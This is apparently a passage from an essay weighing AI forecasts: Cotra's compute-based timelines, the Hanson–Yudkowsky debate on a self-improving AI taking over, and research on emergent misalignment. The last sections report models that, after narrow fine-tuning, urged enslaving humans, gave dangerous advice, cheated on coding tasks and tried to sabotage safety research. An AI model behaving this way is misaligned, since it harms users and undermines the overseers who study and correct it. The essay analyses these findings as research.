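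Effective compute grew about three times as fast as Cotra expected, and algorithms account for about three quarters of that gap on a logarithmic scale. The twelve orders of magnitude would have taken 13 years if she had been wrong only about growth in physical computation, and 18 years if she had been wrong only about algorithms.

Cotra's figure for algorithms rested mainly on one paper about image recognition. According to that paper, the computation needed to match an early network fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers cannot directly optimise for something nobody has built. Even without that adjustment, the trend was a gain of only 1.7 times a year, far below 3.0. Alexander explains that later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones such as image recognition.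 Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

### What the error says about the comparisons

As in Duhem's problem, discussed earlier, the forecast combined a biological premise with several economic and technical ones, and a technical one failed. This case is unusually clear because Cotra stated each premise as a number. With the superforecasters' growth inputs, the same comparisons and weights gave 2090 instead of 2050, so a date in the 2050s did not follow from biology alone.

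For the same reason, a correct date would not have proved the comparisons right. The next table shows when effective compute would reach each of Cotra's medians if it started at 10²³ in 2020 and grew at a constant rate.

| Comparison | At 3.6 times a year | At 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short tasks | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium tasks | 2041 | 2031 |
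| Long tasks | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

Each tenfold increase in the computation required adds about 1.8 years to the forecast at the expected growth rate and one year at the measured rate, so the genome and medium-task comparisons, which differ tenfold, give dates only a year or two apart. If transformative AI arrived in 2031, that would fit the medium-task comparison at the measured rate, but it would also fit the short-task comparison if growth were 5.3 times a year. Estimates of algorithmic progress are too uncertain to rule out an error of that size in the growth rate.

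The growth rate explains only part of the error, however. Alexander cites John Crox, who recalculated a 2023 successor to Cotra's model and got a date of 2030 for AGI. Updating the growth rates alone gave 2034. The rest of the change came from lowering the required computation by almost four orders of magnitude, to fit an estimate of how much AI research existing models could already automate.

Cotra's growth inputs also depended partly on her comparisons. In a passage that Hadshar quotes, she says she set algorithmic progress separately for each comparison, because one that requires little computation should also leave less room for improvement. Her limits on total improvement this century ranged from two to five orders of magnitude. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they would reach the lowest limit in about four years and the highest in about ten and a half.

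One reader of Alexander's review raised the possibility that, if social pressure had favoured a reasonable-sounding date, Cotra might have responded to a higher figure for algorithms by adjusting something else. There is no direct evidence that she worked this way, but readers cannot rule it out from the published inputs. A forecaster could reduce the risk by fixing each input before calculating the date.

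### Observations that could separate the comparisons

The absence of transformative AI already counts a little against the lifetime comparison. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected that about ten models would be trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026. Six years of algorithmic progress, at a factor of three per year, multiply that compute by about 730, to at least 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2020 terms. This is above the lifetime median but less than a hundredth of the median for short tasks. Suppose the lifetime comparison gave a probability of 0.6 that this much compute would be enough for transformative AI, and the other comparisons gave almost none. Its continued absence then favours the others by about 2.5 to 1, and the lifetime comparison's weight falls from 5 to about 2 per cent.

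Cotra proposed a more specific test based on how much computation it takes to train a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed a one-hour horizon and a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ operations per second. Her formula gives 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020. If the number of bytes in the genome set the amount of training instead, it would have cost less than $3 million. Researchers had tried and failed to produce this kind of learning, which Cotra took as substantial evidence against the genome comparison. She had already allowed for this failure when she weighted the comparisons, so it cannot count again as a successful forecast. A new test would record how much computation was used to train the first model that learns this quickly.

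In Cotra's formula, a horizon ten times as long requires ten times the computation for a network of the same size. To test the short, medium and long horizon estimates against each other, researchers would need to vary the length of the tasks used in training. The short estimate gains support if a network trained on five-minute tasks can also do week-long ones, while the longer estimates gain support if it can do them only after training on many week-long examples.

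Alexander argues that the shortest horizon is already ruled out because models can do most tasks that take people seconds and, in February 2026, were close to handling tasks that take a day. But Cotra's horizon refers to the feedback used to train a model, not the tasks the finished model can do. Her short-task comparison explicitly allows for models that learn to plan far ahead without much direct practice. A model that manages day-long projects after training mainly on short tasks would therefore be evidence for that comparison.

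All six comparisons also assume that human designs fall short of natural ones by a fairly predictable amount. A defender of the report, replying to Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025), admits that this assumption has weak support and suggests how to test it. Researchers could choose the measures of performance in advance, compare many more natural and artificial designs, and check whether the gap was also similar across fields in 1950 or 2000. They would also have to explain why brains and networks should be matched by size rather than by the computation used to train them.

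### The critics' record

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the method in an essay soon after the report. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can learn little about one from the other, and that forecasts of this kind had never worked. He also expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant, because if existing methods would take until the 2050s, people would probably find better ones first.

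His conclusion that 2050 was too late has held up well so far. The claim that such forecasts never work is less certain. Moravec's first date failed, but Kurzweil and Legg's prediction of the late 2020s could still prove right. That would be an odd success for the brain comparison, because their simpler calculation left out the computing power needed for training.

The predicted change of approach is harder to judge. Since 2024, developers have improved results by letting models do much more computation while answering. Alexander thinks this change is too small to be what Yudkowsky meant, and that existing methods produced results sooner than Cotra expected. According to a 2026 reply to Alexander, it is exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky meant, and GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times GPT-4's training computation, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times more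 than the last. Without a definition of a new approach set in advance, neither side can count the prediction as a hit or a miss.

Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that much of Yudkowsky's criticism concerned assumptions the report did not make. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended the comparisons as a way to set limits on the date. This is a more modest use, but the limits also depend on the growth rate. In the table above, the evolution estimate moves from 2052 to 2037 with no change in the biology.

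The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's model mostly restated an assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper. Alexander thinks this mattered little, since AI seems likely to arrive before that trend ends. The largest error was one Nostalgebraist mentioned almost in passing, that the forecast for algorithms rested on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later added that Cotra should have used ranges instead of single values for the growth rates, which would have given more probability to early dates.

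The reply to Alexander also defends Yudkowsky's objection to the method. Averaging guesses helps if each is a noisy measurement of the same thing, but not if the process that produced them has no connection to the answer. The reply cites the evolution estimate as a sign of such a process, since over 90 per cent of its computation comes from nematodes, which seem irrelevant to how humans became intelligent. Alexander had noted that the highest and lowest comparisons cancel out, so using only the brain-sized network with medium tasks hardly changes the date. This shows that the nematodes did little harm to the forecast, but it is no reason to believe the remaining comparison.

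The reply concludes that Yudkowsky was right and Cotra was wrong. On when transformative AI will arrive, it is too early to say by how much. Yudkowsky gave few numbers, but Alexander's 2022 essay *Biological Anchors* mentions that he once offered, not entirely seriously, even odds on 2030. If we read this as a probability of 0.5 that transformative AI arrives by the end of that year, we can compare it with the 0.08 from Cotra's model. Arrival by then would favour Yudkowsky by 0.5/0.08, or about 6 to 1, and non-arrival would favour Cotra by 0.92/0.5, or about 1.8 to 1.

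## Economics in the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Yudkowsky had been arguing about the pace of AI for more than a decade when Cotra's report came out. He debated the economist Robin Hanson on a blog in late 2008 and in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange and some later essays in more than 700 pages. "Foom" is their word for a burst of growth in which an AI repeatedly improves itself, using each improvement to make the next, and within weeks or even hours becomes far more capable than anything else in the world.

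Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and have enormous effects. They disagreed about whether one system could outgrow everyone else. Hanson gave less than a 1 per cent chance that a single AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and thought Yudkowsky's figure was over 10 per cent. If we take these as 1 and 10 per cent, such an event would favour Yudkowsky by 10 to 1, but its absence would favour Hanson by only 0.99/0.9, or 1.1 to 1. The main question may therefore never produce much evidence for Hanson, even if he is right. For this reason, people who want to compare the two views have turned to smaller forecasts the men also made.

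### Growth through trade or through insight

Hanson relied on studies of economic growth and innovation. One example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s developed the computer mouse and early forms of hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart planned to use each tool to build better ones, much as a self-improving AI might. But the team never became vastly more productive than others, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that this was because most tools need thousands of small improvements from a large community of builders and users. A leader's advantage also stays small if knowledge leaks out and rivals share standards and depend on one another's products. He therefore expected AI developers to advance together.

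Yudkowsky argued from human evolution. A human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet only humans built a technological civilisation. He inferred that better design had mattered far more than extra brain tissue. People had also never redesigned the brains they invent with, whereas an AI could rewrite itself. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron releases 0.9994 others on average but grows if it releases 1.0006. A small improvement could likewise carry an AI past the point where its progress becomes self-sustaining.

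Hanson calculated that twenty insights, each doubling an AI's ability, would multiply it by about a million (2²⁰). He thought this was far too little, because taking over the world would require growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky replied that two to six orders of magnitude would take an AI from the critical point to advanced nanotechnology. Hanson's factor of a million is six orders of magnitude, enough to cover even Yudkowsky's higher figure, so they disagreed partly about how much growth a takeover requires.

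### How a reviewer scored the debate

During the debate, Hanson read a list of old predictions by Ray Kurzweil and complained that it lacked probabilities and a rival forecast. He and Yudkowsky supplied rival forecasts for each other but rarely gave probabilities. In 2023 a reviewer on the forum LessWrong scored them anyway. To avoid picking convenient quotations, the reviewer used only the book, favoured positions the men had stated more than once, and considered only questions on which the 15 years since the debate had provided strong evidence. For each question, the reviewer asked whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened.

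This test shows which view gave the outcome a lower probability, but not how much lower. Hindsight can also bias the result. Zack Davis had already warned about this in a comment on Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022). Davis thought that explaining why events fit one's own view better than a rival's is not much harder than defending the view itself.

The reviewer gave Hanson three of the five clearer items and concluded that he had probably done a little better than Yudkowsky, but could also see a case for a tie or a large win for Hanson.

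### The five clearer items

Cyc is a database of common-sense facts that programmers led by Douglas Lenat entered by hand, in a form that software can reason with. Hanson admired its "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration" and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge. Yudkowsky called it "just plain awful" as a general AI, because a computer can store a sentence about Paris without knowing anything about Paris. The reviewer scored this item for Yudkowsky, and later progress has strengthened that verdict, since language models learned from ordinary text and did not need Cyc. Hanson also had the order wrong, since, as Davis points out, he had expected AI to be able to use Cyc well before it could use random human writing.

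Hanson thought that whole-brain emulation, in which a computer runs a copy of a scanned human brain, would probably succeed before programmers built AI directly. He expected emulation to take about two to six decades. Yudkowsky expected AI first. The reviewer scored this item for Yudkowsky too, but counted it as a small success because both men were very unsure about dates. The evidence for Yudkowsky's view is stronger in December 2026, when AI does a good deal of skilled work and nobody has emulated a human brain. Hanson's range does not begin until 2028, but the item was about whether emulation or AI would come first.

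Hanson won the other three items. Yudkowsky doubted that AI systems could easily exchange what they had learned. He wrote that if two systems independently formed ideas about an apple, their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". Hanson replied that new technologies start out in many styles and then converge, which makes sharing easier. AI did converge, and most leading models now use the transformer, a type of neural network. The reviewer added that engineers routinely reuse trained networks for new tasks and can combine two networks by averaging their parameters.

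Several commenters disagreed. One said that developers mostly train new systems without reusing old ones, as Yudkowsky would have expected. Another objected that averaging networks works only if they started out the same and shared their early training. These are good objections to the verdict on internal content. But ordinary text turned out to be a common language for AI systems, which Yudkowsky had not counted on. Developers train models on the output of other models, and the agents in Vaid's experiments learned techniques from one another by reading code. It seems fair to credit Hanson with the convergence of designs and to call the rest a draw.

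Yudkowsky expected improvements to an AI's design to be just as hard to pass on. If AI projects stayed as incompatible as they were in 2008, he wrote, self-improvements would "definitely stay put, not spread". Projects have since become more compatible, and a better transformer now helps with language, speech and images. The reviewer considered Hanson entirely correct. One commenter suspected that the reviewer had misread Yudkowsky, whose argument was about improvements an AI makes to itself. That claim remains largely untested because people still direct most of the work.

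Rival laboratories have also stayed close together, as Hanson's view implies. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best public model with secret parameters. The real gap may be larger, since Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Still, there is no single runaway leader if two companies have such models.

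The last of the five items is computing power. Yudkowsky estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996. Hanson wrote after their 2011 debate that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously". The modern boom began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network that its makers could make much larger by training it on graphics chips. From then until 2020, the computation used in training runs doubled about every six months. The reviewer scored this item for Hanson and considered it slightly more important than Cyc.

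A commenter replied that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from reading the transformer paper than from receiving a shipment of modern chips. This cannot be tested directly, but the measured growth rates that Scott Alexander used to check Cotra's forecast allow a rough comparison. On a logarithmic scale, hardware supplied about 54 per cent of the growth in effective compute, and better algorithms supplied the rest. Algorithms have therefore mattered more than Hanson suggested, but the need for hardware still puts a small team with an ordinary computer at a serious disadvantage. Yudkowsky's desktop estimate is hard to refute because it concerns the best possible design, not the best found so far.

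### The three disputed items

Hanson thought an AI would have to inherit much of what people had already worked out. Yudkowsky thought a good enough design would need far less of it, although in 2008 he allowed for an AI that would learn from "a huge pool of e-data". In 2017 he pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which became superhuman at the board game Go without studying human games. Hanson considered this weak evidence because his view allowed for rapid progress by narrow tools. The reviewer leaned slightly towards Hanson because language models need an enormous amount of human writing.

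Today's models make it harder to judge who was right. Their training still begins with human text, but it also includes tasks with automatically checked answers, and they have proved theorems that no person had proved. Hanson seems right about what AI needed to get started, and Yudkowsky about how far it could then go beyond human knowledge.

Yudkowsky also claimed to have been right about simple, general designs. He recalled telling Hanson that people can design cars without a special part of the brain for it, and said that GPT-3 was simpler and more general than even he had argued. The reviewer could not find this argument in the book, but did find a related forecast. Yudkowsky ruled out a future in which many specialised AIs could together do everything a person can, while no single one could. He argued that a machine that matched people at biology research could also learn many other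 jobs.

The reviewer left this item open because the forecast is about how broad an AI's abilities are, not how simple its design is. Yudkowsky has clearly been right about breadth, since the same few models now write software, prove theorems and do office work. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who criticised both men in the comments on Jotto999's post, also thought Yudkowsky looked unusually good on general versus specialised engineering.

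The third dispute is about how many insights AI still needed to reach human level. Yudkowsky thought it needed about ten, or perhaps only one or two. Hanson expected a few large insights and a great many small ones. The reviewer favoured Hanson, citing a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in many little ways. A commenter answered that the transformer was a very simple idea and that GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 mainly in having far more computing power.

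Neither man defined "insight", so each can claim that the same history supports his prediction. Researchers could make the dispute testable by removing one innovation at a time from a modern model and measuring how much more computation it then needs to perform as well. If about ten innovations account for most of the added computation, that would support Yudkowsky.

### What Yudkowsky ruled out

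In December 2008 Yudkowsky listed some outcomes that his view allowed and some that it ruled out, which is closer to a proper forecast than most of the debate. In one allowed outcome, programmers would use huge amounts of hardware to push an AI smoothly up to average human ability, although the AI could not really redesign itself. He thought this unlikely and wrote that it "would count as a hit against me to some degree". This outcome describes the development of language models well, so by his own standard he should lose some credit.

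One outcome he ruled out was an AI of this kind improving smoothly past the level of a very smart person without setting off an intelligence explosion. This forecast is becoming testable. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing code that serves models to users.

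Yudkowsky expected the intelligence explosion to start before many AIs could do AI theory. Each rise in AI's share of research without an explosion is therefore weak evidence against his view. But agents that fail at more than half of AI research tasks are not yet the self-sufficient researchers he had in mind.

### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

Yudkowsky has said that, given how history went, he came off better than Hanson in their debate. Jotto999 objected that in such remarks Yudkowsky boasts of a forecasting record he does not have, and at first wrote that Yudkowsky had "claimed" to have a great one. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo called this unfair, and Jotto999 changed the word to "implied". Kokotajlo agreed that Yudkowsky had barely any track record, but thought the comparison with Hanson was correct because AI was arriving sooner and mattering more than most people had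 expected, and emulations did not look likely to come first.

Christiano thought that Yudkowsky had clearly won on overall optimism about AI, but that a tiny team taking over the world looked even less plausible than in 2008, now that AI projects cost billions of dollars. He was scathing about how Hanson had arrived at a timeline of 300 years. Hanson had asked researchers how far their fields had come towards human level. Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogical reasoning, answered 5 per cent in 20 years, which at a steady pace would mean 400 years for the whole distance. Christiano gave a language model ten of the letter puzzles used in her field, and it got nine right.

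Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, replied that small teams could still lead. He recalled that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 when it released GPT-3. Ten months later, Davis counted about 290 names on GPT-4's contributor list, and Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view. They could settle this point because Habryka had stated his expectation before the list came out.

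Christiano also offered to bet against Yudkowsky on any topic in AI, science or technology. Yudkowsky answered that both of them would forecast the near future by extending current trends, because he expected business as usual until the world started to end. If so, he deserves no special credit when ordinary years turn out as expected, since simply extending trends would predict them just as well.

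Another critic went back further and listed dramatic early predictions, including Yudkowsky's youthful belief that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone within a decade, but admitted to cherry-picking the examples. A defender replied that people who open up a new subject make more big claims, and so more visible mistakes. That is a fair reason to respect Yudkowsky's originality, but it does not make his probabilities more accurate.

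### Hanson's score and the score of economics

How much to trust either man is a separate question from how much to trust his frame. For example, Hanson's support for Cyc came from Lenat, not from economics. Lenat had concluded from an earlier program that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. The table gives the main reason behind each of Hanson's forecasts.

| Hanson's forecast | Main reason | Result by December 2026 |
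|---|---|---|
| Cyc is a promising route to AI | Lenat's experience with an earlier program | Wrong |
| Emulation comes before AI | Technology trends and older AI researchers' pessimism | Almost certainly wrong |
| Designs converge and improvements spread | How new technologies become standardised | Right |
| Computing power matters more than new designs | The history of AI research | Mostly right |
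| AI needs a great deal of human knowledge | Growth through accumulated innovations | Partly right |
| AI needs many small insights | The usual pattern of innovation | Undecided |
| Software as a whole outdoes people before one program can pass for a person | Specialisation and trade | Wrong |

The reviewer did not count the last forecast, which comes from a 1999 essay that Hanson quoted in the debate. Hanson argued that people who imagine the future underestimate how much everyone depends on everyone else. He suggested that software might become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to make a single module that could pass as human in conversation. Instead, single models learned to converse much as people do while software as a whole still fell far short of human ability. Hanson wrote only that this "may" happen, so it is a mild miss, but the forecast followed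 from the economic frame more directly than anything he said about Cyc.

The two items on sharing also overlap, because both depend on AI developers settling on one kind of design. If we count them as one, the reviewer's score of three to two for Hanson becomes two to two. Economics alone then has one clear success and one mild failure, and the other items are partial, undecided or due to other reasoning.

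Yudkowsky's better forecast about general AI also relied partly on an economic comparison. He described human abilities as products of an "economy of mind", in which specialised parts of the brain pass information along production lines. A machine with only one humanlike skill would resemble a global economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs. Both men reasoned from specialisation, but Hanson compared the economy to the whole software industry, while Yudkowsky compared it to a single mind.

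### Hanson's rule

Hanson argued that people should rely on abstractions that have already worked on subjects they know well. An abstraction, in his sense, keeps some features of a thing and ignores the rest, as when an economist describes very different industries by their growth rates. It is easy to invent an abstraction that seems to explain the past, so Hanson wanted people to test new ones where evidence is plentiful and apply only the successful ones to unfamiliar subjects. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things," he wrote. Economists had tested their ideas about growth for decades, whereas Yudkowsky had worked out many of his ideas himself.

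Yudkowsky asked which tested abstraction could have predicted the arrival of human intelligence. Hanson conceded that an observer at the time might not have had enough evidence to find one. A rule that usually works could therefore fail in the rare cases that matter most.

Yudkowsky also objected that the same past can support several abstractions. For decades, the computing power of chips doubled about every two years. Perhaps progress simply took that long, or perhaps it depended on how fast the researchers could think. Nobody could tell these apart while all the researchers had human brains, but they lead to different forecasts if the researchers run on the chips. Let C be computing power relative to today, and r its present growth rate:

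dC/dt = rC gives C = eʳᵗ

dC/dt = rC² gives C = 1/(1 − rt)

The second equation applies if researchers think C times as fast. With a doubling time of two years, r is about 0.35 per year. The first equation gives steady doubling, while the second gives infinite computing power after 2.9 years, which is impossible. Hanson answered that such models leave out diminishing returns and everything else that slows growth. He said that in real economies, many such feedback loops usually add up to ordinary exponential growth.

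Yudkowsky then applied the rule to Hanson's model of an economy with machine workers, which left out minds that think faster than people. He asked how many new assumptions Hanson could add to a tested theory before it became an untested one. This is the strongest objection to the rule, because a theory's success in human economies does not test the assumption that an economy of AIs would work the same way.

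The reviewer thought the rule had held up well. Yudkowsky's forecasts about computing power, based on brains and evolution, had mostly failed, while Hanson's economic forecasts about convergence had succeeded. This gives the rule some support, but only from about one independent result on each side. Hanson's success was also about companies and researchers copying one another, which economists had studied closely, while his mistake about specialised software was about what a single program could learn to do, which economists had not studied closely.

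A narrower rule would fit this record better, under which an abstraction is used for the kinds of question on which it has already produced good forecasts. Economics would then be a good guide to competition between AI companies while people run them, but a doubtful one to the speed of research that AI mostly does itself. Companies could start to test economics on research speed by recording how much their research speeds up as AI does more of the work. If AI's share doubles and progress hardly speeds up, that would support Hanson's point about diminishing returns.

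## Psychology: AI assistants as human-like characters

Hanson wanted people to reason about AI with ideas that had already worked on familiar subjects. One such subject is other people, whose behaviour everyone has had years of practice at predicting. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that much of this practice carries over to AI assistants. They liken a language model to an author, and the assistant that users talk with to one of the author's characters.

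In pre-training, a network learns to continue novels, speeches and forum arguments. It does this better if it keeps track of what the people in them want and believe, so it learns to simulate many characters, or personas. Post-training then selects one of these, called the Assistant, and refines it. To predict the effect of a piece of training, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give the trained answer to the training prompt. They expect the training to make the Assistant more like that character in general, not only on similar prompts.

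Bayes' rule gives a strict version of this idea. If the character could be either malicious or helpful, each training example changes the odds between the two:

new odds (malicious to helpful) = old odds × Pr(answer | malicious) / Pr(answer | helpful)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds in favour of malice start at 1 to 1,000. A malicious programmer slips a security flaw into a simple program 30 per cent of the time, and a helpful one does so by accident 1 per cent of the time. Each flawed program multiplies the odds by 30, so three raise them to 27 to 1. Marks and colleagues think the strict version is somewhat too strong, partly because post-training also creates a few internal features that the pre-trained network lacked.

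They don't claim that the general idea is original, and they cite Andreas (2022), the online writer janus (2022), Hubinger and colleagues (2023), Shanahan and colleagues (2023), Byrnes (2024) and Nostalgebraist (2025). The core of the frame is therefore older than the experiments that are now its main evidence, so someone could have used it to forecast their results.

### Training on insecure code

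In the best known of these experiments, reported in *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on about 6,000 examples. In each, a user who appears to be a beginner asks for simple Python code and receives code with a security flaw that the answer does not mention. Afterwards the model also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. When asked for three thoughts about humans and AI, it said that AIs are superior and should enslave humans. It also gave users dangerous advice and expressed admiration for the Nazis. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many others.

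They trained other copies of the model on different data to find out what caused the effect.

| Training data | Answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, flaw not disclosed | Sometimes misaligned |
| Secure code | Normal |
| Insecure code that the user requests for a security class | Almost always normal |
| Agreeing to harmful requests | Almost always normal on the main questions |
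| Number sequences with sinister associations, such as 666 | Sometimes misaligned, if the question's format resembles the training data |
| Ordinary number sequences | Normal |

The same code had very different effects depending on whether the user had asked for the flaw. In an April 2025 talk, also titled *Emergent Misalignment*, Owain Evans added that models with only pre-training show the effect too, at least when the question is embedded in a coding template. This rules out post-training as the cause.

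The effect also appears in more realistic training. Evans described some of this work in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. Anthropic let a Claude model learn to cheat on coding tasks during something close to its normal post-training, and the model then tried to sabotage safety research. Anthropic also found some unintended misalignment in models it had trained for internal testing to answer every request, including harmful ones.

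### Measuring the effect

After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time to eight questions the researchers selected. On 48 questions they preregistered, the rate was 5.7 per cent, barely above the 5.2 per cent for a model trained to agree to harmful requests. One critic concluded that misalignment does not spread easily from code to other subjects. But the two models differ, since the one trained on insecure code still refuses most harmful requests.

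Later studies found higher rates. The *Peer Review File* for the *Nature* version of the paper cites 48 per cent for GPT-4.1 after training on insecure code, and 40 to 51 per cent after training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, reached only 5 to 18 per cent after training on such advice. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports up to 36 per cent for one small model, while another reached 10 per cent only after three passes through the data.

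These figures depend on an AI judge that labels each answer. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes how the usual judge can mislabel answers. The researchers trained a small model on ordinary datasets, including one of fantasy stories. When a user asked about scuba diving without lessons, the model trained on stories gave a rambling, almost fictional answer. The judge counted some answers like this as misaligned, although the model had only carried over the style of its training data. When the researchers told the judge what the training data contained and asked it to count only a general change of character, most of the apparent misalignment disappeared. The rest varied between types of question, which does not look like one consistent evil persona.

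One of the original researchers replied that reporting 15 per cent instead of 5 hardly matters if the aim is to show that the effect exists, but matters a great deal when comparing models. That seems right, so anyone who forecasts a rate should set the judge's instructions beforehand.

### What researchers expected

Evans told 80,000 Hours that he was not aware of any model or argument that had predicted emergent misalignment. Before publication, his team ran what he called a little survey, asking people whether they could predict the result without telling them that the team already had a surprising one. The respondents did not expect it. Evans gave no probabilities or number of respondents, so a Brier score cannot be calculated, and the team did not ask anyone to reason from the persona view. The survey still suggests that a baseline forecaster in early 2025 would have given the result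 a low probability.

A character-based explanation followed quickly. In the April talk, Evans reasoned that a well-behaved assistant is unlikely to write insecure code and a malicious one is more likely to, so each training step makes the assistant slightly more malicious. Nothing in the data counteracts this. He later added that an assistant who is sneaky about Python and ethical about everything else would have a very strange personality, unlike anyone in the pre-training data. Marks and colleagues gave a similar explanation in 2026. All of this is accommodation, since everyone knew the result by then.

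The persona view does fairly well by Worrall's standard for old evidence, because nobody could have adjusted its 2022 version to fit an experiment from 2025. But to get from training on flawed code to admiration for Hitler, we also have to assume which character the model adopts. Careless programmers and pranksters write insecure code too. If training had produced a sloppy assistant who made arithmetic mistakes, the same theory would have explained that just as easily.

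Even after a model's behaviour is known, it is not obvious which character fits it. OpenAI researchers searched a misaligned GPT-4o for the features that most strongly controlled its behaviour. According to the *Peer Review File*, the top five were a "toxic persona", three kinds of sarcasm or satire, and descriptions of what not to do. A forecast that the model would act like a sincere villain would therefore have been only partly right.

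### Asking for the bad behaviour

Marks and colleagues compare a remedy called inoculation prompting to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully. Developers who have to train a model on bad examples add an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. A helpful programmer who has been asked for insecure code supplies it about as often as a malicious one, so the ratio in the formula above is close to 1 and the odds barely change.

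Two papers with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, introduced the remedy in October 2025. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three training sets that cause emergent misalignment. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code, but gave far fewer misaligned answers elsewhere. In another experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and capital letters. After the researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model later answered in English, often in capitals.

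The persona view does not get credit for forecasting this. The remedy was first tested in a comparison, published in February 2025, in which users requested insecure code for a class. Betley and colleagues designed it to isolate the cause of the effect, so they presumably suspected that the request might matter. But a referee complained that their manuscript contained little about the hypotheses behind the experiments, and none of these papers cites a forecast made from the persona view before that test. Tan and colleagues suggested that a model "perceives" malign intent in the training data and that the instruction explains that intent away, but they offered this to account for results they already had.

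The other paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), did contain a forecast, the hypothesis that an instruction protects better the more strongly it brings out the bad behaviour before training. Wichers and colleagues tested this across many instructions in five cases. The correlation between the strength of the behaviour beforehand and the protection was 0.57 for cheating on code tests, 0.57 for flattery, 0.69 for abusive replies and 0.90 for a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. A straight line therefore explains from about a third to four fifths of the variation, which is the correlation squared. The forecast failed in the fifth case, where no instruction made the model cheat beforehand but several still protected it.

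The hypothesis has a respectable record, but it did not come from thinking about characters. Tan and colleagues suggest a simpler mechanism that would also explain this record. Training penalises a model by −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the training answer. If an instruction raises p from 0.01 to 0.9, the penalty falls from 4.6 to 0.1, so training does little to change the model. This mechanism and the persona view lead to nearly the same predictions for most instructions, so the success of inoculation prompting hardly favours one over the other.

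Some results fit the persona view badly. Wichers and colleagues found that the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct", although it is hard to see how the two imply different characters. Tan and colleagues trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. Most people would call such a character eccentric, yet the model became misaligned, and telling it during training that it was evil reduced the misalignment.

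### Tests since February 2026

The persona view now has a dated statement, so later results can be used to test it. Marks and colleagues wrote that post-training mostly reuses the internal representations of character that pre-training created. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tested something close to this three months later. A persona vector is a pattern of activity in the network that corresponds to a trait, and adding the pattern can strengthen the trait. Vectors taken from an early stage of pre-training still changed the same traits in the finished assistant. This counts as a successful prediction, but not a risky one, because Marks and colleagues had already cited similar findings. If the result had a probability of 0.95 under the persona view and 0.85 according to a forecaster relying only on the earlier papers, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1.

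*Whether, Not Which* (2026) cites as further support the finding that models encode emotion in text equally well before and after post-training. This is weaker evidence, since a network could recognise an angry sentence without simulating an assistant that gets angry. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) addresses the more useful question of how much of a finished assistant's behaviour researchers can understand by examining the pre-trained model alone. If the Assistant is a character that the model learned during pre-training, researchers should be able to understand most of its behaviour this way.

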